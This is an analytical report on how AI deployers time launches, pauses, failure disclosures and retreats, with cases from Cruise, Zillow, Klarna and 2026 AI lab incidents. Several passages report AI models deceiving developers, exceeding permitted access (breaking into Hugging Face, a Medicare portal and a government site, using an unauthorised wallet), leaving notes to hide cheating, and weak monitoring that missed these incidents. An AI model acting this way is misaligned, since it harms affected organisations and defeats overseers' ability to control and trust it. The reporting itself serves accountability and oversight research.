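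The pressure to showcase products explains this case poorly. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it hadn't announced the update, and its account mentions no public deadline. The fault made the product more pleasant to use, and it got through because the company gave too much weight to whether people liked it, which cancelling press events wouldn't have prevented.

### When the date gave way

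In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model performed badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Saachi Jain, now the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

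OpenAI had plenty of reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had already released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that month, a pace Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. News of the cancellation also came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, so this doesn't fully meet the definition of validated performance. But a company's own test is more believable when the result leads it to cancel a product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the planned launch slipped by weeks.

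Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development, the long pretraining stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued.

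In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only about a twentieth of its length. One likely reason is that much of the research leading to stronger models can continue while a single training run is delayed. Six weeks may still be long enough to fix important security weaknesses, but by this estimate the delay would add very little time to prepare for dangerous AI.

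### Can a pause be a signal?

A company can gain from publicly holding back a model as well as from launching one. OpenAI shelved its model the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that technology companies were under new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models. Visible caution could reassure officials and customers, and perhaps head off stricter rules.

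By Spence's reasoning, a pause should impress outsiders only if a careless company would lose too much by doing the same. A company gives up almost nothing by pausing if its product wasn't ready or it was short of computers anyway. OpenAI's decision looks fairly convincing because the company gave up a launch planned for the following month. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, which is slight evidence that the announcement wasn't staged, though companies sometimes leak their own news.

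Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. Its small effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive suggests that the delay may cost Anthropic little, but the commercial cost could be larger if a rival releases its model first. Amodei committed to a minimum length, which outsiders can check more easily than OpenAI's promise to resume training when it was "confident" in additional safeguards. It would help more to know what Anthropic has to fix before January, and whether it will wait longer if it doesn't succeed.

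Publicity doesn't make a pause or a launch insincere. Even if a company holds back a deceptive model purely to please the White House, users are safer, whereas a launch for applause can expose them to a system that doesn't work. The main danger of a pause for show is that officials may accept it in place of something more useful, such as an outside audit.

### The case for iterative deployment

Holding a system back until testers have found every fault would mean never releasing it, because testers can only look for problems they have thought of, and millions of users will try things that nobody expected. According to OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, the company had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so its testers paid too little attention to that use. Releasing early in small steps also gives schools, employers and lawmakers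 time to adjust, instead of presenting them with a much more powerful system all at once.

The argument is strongest when the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, but it couldn't take back advice that someone had already acted on, and it acknowledged that the update could encourage impulsive actions. Uber could correct its software after the crash in Tempe, but it couldn't reverse Herzberg's death.

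The size of each rollout step matters too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose a faulty update leads one user in a million to do something seriously harmful in a week. If everyone has the update, that is 500 people. A trial on 1% of users would limit the number to about five, but five cases among five million people would be easy to miss. A company therefore has to look for the harm it is worried about, rather than assume an update is safe because no problems surfaced in the trial.

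This makes monitoring as important as the release. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but the test mainly measured whether they liked it, and a flattering model is likely to score well on that. Uber had cameras on its operators but seldom checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It should have watched more closely after that, especially once it removed the second person from each car.

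People should also know that they are taking part in a trial, and ideally be able to refuse. Google told Bard's users that it was experimental. OpenAI told users of the sycophantic model almost nothing, but has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list each update's known limitations. Informing users doesn't protect anyone else. Herzberg hadn't agreed to help test a car, nor had the owners of the government websites agreed to help test OpenAI's agents.

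The NTSB accepted that developers of self-driving cars learn by trial and error, and it didn't ask them to stop using public roads. It did ask for several layers of protection so that no single error would be fatal. Running the triage tool alongside the nurses would give patients the same kind of protection.

### Rivalry for users or display?

Most of these companies wanted to win customers as well as attention, and both motives harm testing in much the same way. Passengers and investors notice a jerky ride, but they are unlikely to notice how a car would respond to a rare emergency. A company that wants to please either group will be tempted to spend the last week before a launch on the faults that group can see.

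A company's actions after the launch should help show whether it was competing for users or wanted only headlines. A company competing for users has to keep fixing its product, as Google did with Bard, which it improved over the following year and renamed Gemini. This is at best a rough test, because a company that wanted only headlines may also keep a weak product running to avoid the embarrassment of closing it.

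Another clue is whether the date mattered more than the product. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o a week after Google's conference instead of the day before, the model would have been just as useful and testers would have had twice as long, but the launch would have drawn less attention. Some people who saw the headlines in May presumably tried the model and kept using it, so even a launch timed to upstage a rival may have been an effort to win users.

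## Do showcase incentives lead deployers to hide failures?

A company that has just been applauded for a launch has an obvious reason to hide the system's failures, but economists have long argued that it should disclose them anyway. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reasoned that if buyers take silence as bad news, any seller whose product isn't the worst on the market does better by publishing what it knows. Hotz and Xiao note that Paul Milgrom made the same argument independently that year.

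Suppose five vendors sell triage tools, and each has privately measured how many patients in 100 its tool ranks correctly. The results are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If nobody publishes, hospitals assume each tool scores the average, 70, so the vendors with 80 and 90 gain by publishing. Hospitals then assume the silent tools average 60, so the vendor with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the vendor with 60 publishes. The last vendor can stay silent, but hospitals now know its tool is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

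Market pressure leads vendors to disclose poor results only if hospitals know that every vendor has a result, can trust what vendors publish, and realize that a vendor that publishes nothing probably has a poor result. Publishing also has to cost very little. These conditions often don't hold for AI.

### Why silence about AI can be safe

Vendors can hide bad test results because outsiders often don't know whether a test took place. Suppose that 50 of 100 vendors have good tools, and that 50 of the 100 have tested their tools. The 25 with good results publish them, and the 25 with bad results don't. Of the 75 silent vendors, 25 have a good tool that they never tested. A hospital that knows these figures should still give a silent vendor a one-in-three chance of having a good tool, so a vendor with a bad result benefits from being mistaken for one that never tested. If only 10 vendors had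 tested, 45 of the 95 silent vendors would have good tools. That is 47%, barely below the 50% for all vendors. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out a general version of this problem in 1985.

Failures after a launch are even easier to hide. A hospital can ask a vendor for test results, but it won't know to ask about an incident it has never heard of. The manager in the earlier example was relying on this when he or she expected half of all failures to stay hidden.

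Results are also hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but a model may score well only because it learned in training to do well on the test. A company can also publish a true result that flatters its product, as Babylon Health did with results from invented patients.

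Hotz and Xiao add that two competitors may both withhold information about their products even if disclosing it is free and everyone would believe it. When products differ in several ways, better information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces both companies to cut prices.

Even a company that sells little-known billing software prefers to keep its failures private, so the incentive to hide them doesn't depend on a showcase. Publicity gives a deployer more to lose by admitting a failure, but it also attracts people who look for failures, as it did with New York's chatbot. Theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

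### The Cruise crash

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had a lot to lose in the autumn of 2023. In August, California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

On the night of 2 October, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan but could not avoid hitting her. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car was designed to pull over after a side collision, so instead of staying where it was, it drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The woman was seriously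 injured.

Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate how it dealt with officials and the press. In the first few hours, staff didn't know about the dragging. They showed journalists an early video and issued a statement that blamed the Nissan's driver. By the next morning, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise neither corrected the statement nor gave journalists the full video.

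That day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in any of the meetings.

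The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive left in November.

### Concealment or poor leadership?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and concluded that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead regulators. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination", an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and the company's basic misunderstanding of its obligations to them.

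Cruise was paying the law firm, and failing to establish intent doesn't prove innocence. But a firm that wanted to protect its client would hardly have written so harshly about the client's leaders. Cruise also didn't publish the report entirely by choice. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) notes that a judge had directed it to submit the report with its offer to settle the case.

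The presenters brought a video of the dragging to the meeting, which is the best evidence that they had not planned to hide it. It is harder to excuse that when the video stalled, they did not tell officials what they had missed, which would have taken one sentence. The firm says leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that the Cruise car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the crash. They wanted to protect the company's image, so they talked about the part of the story that helped them. Any company wrongly blamed for a crash might do the same, whether or not it was running a showcase.

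Some of the commentary on the report was careless. Luu read five news stories about it, then skimmed the original, and suspected that four of the stories were written by people who had not read the report.

The firm's conclusion about intent also concerned what staff said in the briefings. Cruise left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA the day after the crash, and internet connection problems could not explain that omission. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company with filing a false report to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. Companies sometimes admit more than they believe to avoid a trial, but the admission is still the strongest evidence of concealment. Poor leadership is a fairly good explanation for the briefings but a much weaker one for the written report.

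NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise, which faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California over allegations of a cover-up, had offered to pay $75,000. It eventually paid $112,500. The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. A company deciding whether to hide a failure therefore has much more to fear from a regulator that can revoke its permit, but chatbot developers don't usually need one.

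### The failures AI developers published in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its models had done things they shouldn't. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 cases there by 16 October. Many of the cases that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic published arose in training, testing or internal use rather than in showcase deployments, and some involved no deployment at all. But the same companies sell and promote these models, so they have similar reasons to keep quiet about these cases.

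In one of OpenAI's cases, a model looking for data got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed figures. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It didn't learn of three of the June incidents until August or September.

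A company can't hide a failure it doesn't know about. Late discovery points to weak monitoring, which OpenAI conceded. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company blamed inadequate security controls and models that had improved faster than it expected. But weak monitoring can also benefit a company, because one that spends its money on launches instead of on checking its logs will find fewer failures to disclose.

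The Australian case caused the most anger. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 10 September, 84 days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

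OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach should be counted from when somebody at the company found out, so the 84 days don't measure it. The Australian public heard about the breach only in late September, about two weeks after the agency did. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government too. A government embarrassed by a weak website also has a reason to delay disclosure.

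### Anthropic's searches

An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July, during a test in which it visited randomly selected websites, according to KYW Newsradio's *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) quotes the police department calling the delay "unacceptable".

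Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers this type of behaviour and others, such as getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", though the police evidently took the matter more seriously. It also said that it had notified every government agency involved. It left out the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was sensible, but it meant outsiders couldn't ask those organisations whether they agreed about the impact.

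A company can miss its own failures even when it is trying to disclose them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Without METR's request, the fourth case might have stayed unknown for much longer.

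The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how contractors who rated Anthropic's models used them for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biological advice. About 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February, while the gap was still open, it had published a risk report that rated the risk "very low". In August it changed that rating to "low". The February rating was too favourable, but an honest mistake explains it at least as well as concealment.

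### What the public version leaves out

A company can also disclose a failure to a reviewer without disclosing it to the public. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read a version of Anthropic's August report containing material withheld from the public. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But some of the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

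Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It was stricter in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions.

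Readers are better off knowing that something is missing, and in Grossman's theory they would assume the worst about it. But a company might redact excellent results to keep them from competitors, so readers can't tell whether it removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. They have to rely on METR, which has seen the evidence but can't show it to them.

Deployers may be able to publish more without revealing secrets. Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to check the August risk report against internal records. The review criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and suggested that it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident out of the report.

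### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

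The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides may be partly right. An AI company needs rules about confidential information, and a person can break them while doing useful work. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's response was fair. Either way, a researcher who isn't sure what the rules allow may now tell an evaluator less. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff who were overruled about disclosing an incident could take the matter to senior leaders. They are less likely to do so if they think they could lose their jobs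 for it.

Neither account connects the dismissals with a showcase. OpenAI had commercial, legal and security reasons to control what information left the company, regardless of any concern about publicity.

### When admitting a failure pays

Companies can also benefit from disclosing failures. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, presented OpenAI's first batch of reports as a move towards openness. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard for disclosure, and that it hoped to help shape one. A company that publishes its failures first may seem more honest than its rivals and gain some influence over later rules for the whole industry.

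Some failures also make a product look powerful. Breaking out of a test and into another company's computers is dangerous, but it is also difficult, so a model that does it may impress a customer who wants a capable agent or an investor who wants to own part of one. The same incident reflects less well on the company's security. Fried and Sabin report that many experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the cases.

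One way to judge a disclosure is therefore whether it embarrasses the company or only makes its model sound powerful. Anthropic's admission that it had left its biological filters off for eleven months is persuasive because it is hard to boast about. But The Next Web, which considered the filters the more serious matter, noted that most coverage of the August report led with the change in the misalignment rating. A company that wanted credit for candour without much damage could publish a dramatic story and a dull one together, and count on reporters to choose the dramatic one. There is no evidence that Anthropic planned this.

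Disclosing failures to look good can still protect people, just as delaying a launch to look good can. It becomes a problem when officials treat the disclosure as a complete record, because the company chooses what to include.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's own framework has different deadlines and covers much more.

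| Rule | Deadline | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
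| **New York's RAISE Act** | 72 hours | Largely the same list, after amendments brought the law closer to California's |
| **OpenAI's framework** | 6 business days if a case is ready to publish, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | Misbehaviour that staff flag and safety teams decide to disclose |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a thief who copies them has copied the model. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

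Under these definitions, probably neither state would have heard about the Medicare breach or the false police tip, because nobody was hurt and neither incident came close to a catastrophe. The nearest match among OpenAI's cases may be one in which models left instructions for their future selves to hide evidence of cheating, but the company would first have to decide that this behaviour had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

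OpenAI's framework would cover all of these cases, but its slowest track has no fixed time limit and generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, such as the Medicare breach. There is good reason to delay publishing a flaw, since others could exploit it before its owner has fixed it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner privately.

The state deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. If a 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI in June, the company could have discovered a June incident in September and still reported it on time. A duty to report every incident it finds may give a company a reason to look less hard for them, unless the law also requires it to monitor its systems.

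California law protects staff who assess AI risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Cruise was already under a stricter reporting rule than either state now applies to AI developers. NHTSA required it to report a serious crash within a day, whether or not anyone thought the crash was catastrophic. Cruise filed a report but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The rule did not prevent the omission, but it gave prosecutors a written statement they could prove was false.

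## What happens when deployers retreat?

A company may keep using an AI system after admitting that it failed, and may also drop one without admitting any failure. Its stated reasons for withdrawing a system can be as hard to check as its reasons for launching it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, 14 months after the crash in San Francisco, and cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

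### Ways of backing out

If the hypothetical hospital found that its triage tool ranked patients badly, it could shut the tool down and say so publicly. It could limit the tool to certain cases, perhaps cuts and sprains, or have nurses rank patients again and keep the tool as a second opinion. It could announce that the past year had been a completed pilot. Or the nurses could stop looking at the tool's rankings while the hospital's website continued to advertise it.

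Deployers usually leave a record when they formally shut down a system, and large job losses or a write-off can force them to announce it. When they quietly stop using a system, they leave almost no record, so any list of abandoned AI systems will omit many that nobody contested. Relabelling a system leaves a misleading record. New York, for example, announced that its chatbot's "beta test" had ended, though the service had been open to the whole city for more than two years.

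A retreat doesn't prove that the deployment was premature, let alone that it was a showcase. The supplier may run out of money, as happened with "Ed" in Los Angeles, or a better tool may come along. Careful organisations also stop when a trial goes badly, so a field with no retreats would be more worrying than one with many.

### Why organisations hang on

The best-known psychological explanation for late retreats is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing project because they were responsible for starting it. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students each played a manager dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. They then read that the chosen part had done well or badly, and received another $20 million to divide. Students whose own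 choice had done badly gave that part about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the chosen part between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

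Real projects involve pressures that a classroom exercise leaves out. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists the social and reputational damage of admitting failure among the forces that may keep people committed to a failing project. A chief executive who has presented a tool on stage would have to admit failure more publicly than one who installed it quietly. But the experimental evidence that such pressure drives escalation is weak. Sleesman and colleagues, who reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012, found that past spending was associated with escalation, while it made little difference whether other people would evaluate the decision. However, an imagined audience may not exert the same pressure as a real one.

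Continuing can also be sensible. Suppose the hospital has spent $5 million on its tool, and another $1 million would make it work and bring benefits worth $2 million. The hospital should continue, because it would lose $4 million in total instead of $5 million. An outsider who saw only the total loss might call this escalation.

Fashion seems to lead organisations to start things more reliably than it leads them to stop. In *Asymmetric Effects of Fashions on the Formation and Dissolution of Networks*, Yue (2012) studied which companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, midsized and small US firms, shared a director or executive with an internet company between 1996 and 2006, a period that included the dot-com boom and crash. Yue identified 507 new ties and 503 that ended.

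Conventional companies formed more ties with internet companies when internet companies were popular. By Yue's estimates, an extra 100,000 favourable articles in a year went with about 14% more new ties. A company also formed about 66% more new ties when the share of other companies in its industry with such ties was ten percentage points higher. But neither press coverage nor other companies' behaviour had a detectable effect on when ties ended.

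Yue's explanation is that companies relied on fashion until they had first-hand knowledge of an internet company, and then relied on that knowledge. Companies that already shared a director with an internet company were less swayed by fashion when forming new ties of this kind, and the ties they formed at the height of the boom lasted longer. Saving face plays no part in this explanation. Applied to AI, it suggests that hype may lead a company to adopt a system, but experience decides whether the company keeps it. This is reassuring only if people can learn from experience whether the system works. Sharing a director also costs little and rarely hurts anyone, so Yue's results can't show how long a company would keep an expensive or dangerous system.

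### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

Public bodies have fewer financial results that could force them to retreat, so outsiders might be expected to play a larger part. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated decision systems that government agencies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They included any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making, whether or not it used machine learning. They asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword.

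The researchers found 61 cases, but acknowledged that their list might be incomplete. Most of the governments they studied had no public register of AI systems, so an agency could drop one without outsiders knowing it had existed. Eighteen of the 61 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition, and so may not have been retreats. Three systems ended during development, nine after a pilot, and 31 after agencies had put them into use.

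| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Number of the 61 cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

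The numbers add up to more than 61 because most systems ended for several reasons. The most common reason was officials' own doubts about effectiveness, which is more encouraging than Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations avoid inspecting their work. But once a system was in use, officials seldom cancelled it on their own. Of the 31 cancelled at that stage, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge. The researchers found many of their cases through the press, so these figures probably exaggerate how often press coverage leads to cancellation.

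Outside pressure could also take years to work. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits and had to return the money. Michigan's system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. In both places, the people accused had to prove their innocence, and some suffered severe financial hardship. Redden and colleagues report that robodebt ran for nearly four years and that Michigan used its system to assess fraud for two, even though reviews, press coverage and legal challenges had made the harm clear.

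Neither looks much like a showcase. Both governments hoped to recover money, and when someone paid a mistaken demand without complaint, it would have looked like a success. Officials therefore had a reason to continue even if stopping would not have embarrassed them.

Contracts can also make it harder to retreat. When an automated welfare system in Indiana failed to work as promised, the supplier still expected the state to honor the contract, and the two sued each other. The German state of Baden-Württemberg managed its retreat better. It tried a system for predicting burglaries, commissioned an independent evaluation, and decided after four years not to continue.

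### Four companies

Companies have clearer financial reasons to stop than governments do, but their retreats may not attract as much publicity as their launches. Four well-known cases differ in how much AI the company gave up.

| Company | Publicity at launch | Publicity at retreat | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Ambitious forecasts to investors from 2018 | A results announcement in November 2021 that made international news | Automated price estimates on its website |
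| McDonald's | An investor conference and a joint announcement with IBM in 2021 | A memo to restaurant owners that reached the trade press in June 2024 | Plans for voice ordering with other technology |
| Klarna | A press release full of performance figures in February 2024 | Interviews with the chief executive in May 2025 | The same AI assistant, with more work |
| Commonwealth Bank | Claims about falling call numbers in July 2025 | An apology in August 2025 after a union challenge | A wider AI programme |

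Zillow, an American property website, lost the most money. In 2018 it began Zillow Offers, which used pricing models to decide what to pay for houses, then repaired and resold them. Zillow originally expected the business to bring in $20 billion a year by 2024. The Verge (2021) reports that in August 2021 Zillow was still praising its "pricing models and automation" and had arranged a loan of about $450 million to expand the business.

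Less than three months later, Zillow closed its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter but sold only 3,032, and lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, according to Michigan Public (2021). GeekWire reports that Zillow had 9,790 homes left, so the loss came to roughly $31,000 per home. The company cut a quarter of its 6,400 staff (CBS News' *Zillow to lay off 25% of its workforce and shutter house-flipping service*). Its shares fell 11% during the day and another 8% that evening, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

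Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%* attributes the closure to an algorithm that wasn't up to the task. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, put it more gently and said that house prices had been much less predictable than the company expected. The company also said that the business would need too much capital. A pricing model can do well in tests and still lose money in this business. Suppose that half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that it is right on average. Owners know their own homes, so 80% of those with a high offer accept, but only 20% of those with a low one. Out of 100 offers, the company buys 40 homes for 5% too much and 10 for 5% too little. On average it overpays by

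(40 × 5% − 10 × 5%) / 50 = 3%.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Zillow had raised its offers in 2021 to catch up with Opendoor, a rival. Competition for houses therefore explains the overpaying better than showcase incentives do. Zillow retreated faster than the deployers of the public systems because its mistakes appeared in its accounts within months. Its first explanation was still incomplete. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reports that when Zillow paused buying two weeks before the closure, it blamed a backlog of renovations. In 2022 the company began passing sellers' requests for offers to Opendoor, which let Zillow stay in the market without owning the houses.

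McDonald's was candid early on about the limits of its drive-through AI. In June 2021 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told an investor conference that ten restaurants near Chicago were using AI to take drive-through orders. He said that it got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to help with about one in five. That October, IBM agreed to buy the McDonald's unit that had developed the technology, and the companies said they would develop it together. A year after Kempczinski's talk, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG put the system's accuracy in the low 80% range.

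By June 2024, more than 100 McDonald's restaurants were using the voice-ordering system. They made up under 1% of the company's American restaurants, so it was fair to call this a test. Customers had already posted videos of the system's mistakes, including one in which it added bacon to ice cream. McDonald's told the restaurants' owners that it would switch the system off by 26 July, the trade magazine Restaurant Business reported. The company had admitted the trial's weaknesses in advance, and it gave up only on this supplier's system. It said that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future, and in 2025 it described plans to bring more AI into its drive-throughs.

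In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in one month, two-thirds of the total. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and would improve profits by an estimated $40 million that year. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell sharply.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. It reversed its policy on human staff while giving the AI more work, although many reports treated the change as a U-turn. That November, it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. These are the company's own figures,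 and the savings don't show whether customers got better answers. Klarna had a reason to advertise its AI because it was preparing to sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange, which it did in September 2025, but the savings it claimed were an equally good reason to use the AI.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly considered all its needs, and let the staff keep their jobs.

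Simple arithmetic might have raised doubts earlier. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, so the bot could have replaced all of them only if each of the 2,000 calls had taken about 51 minutes of staff time. The bank may have expected the bot to take on more calls later, and staff do more than answer the phone, but the gap is large. The decision to cut the jobs was premature, whatever the quality of the bot. The bank wanted lower costs, and the case attracted far more attention when it backed down than when it introduced the bot. The bank announced a partnership with OpenAI that same month.

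### What the failure statistics count

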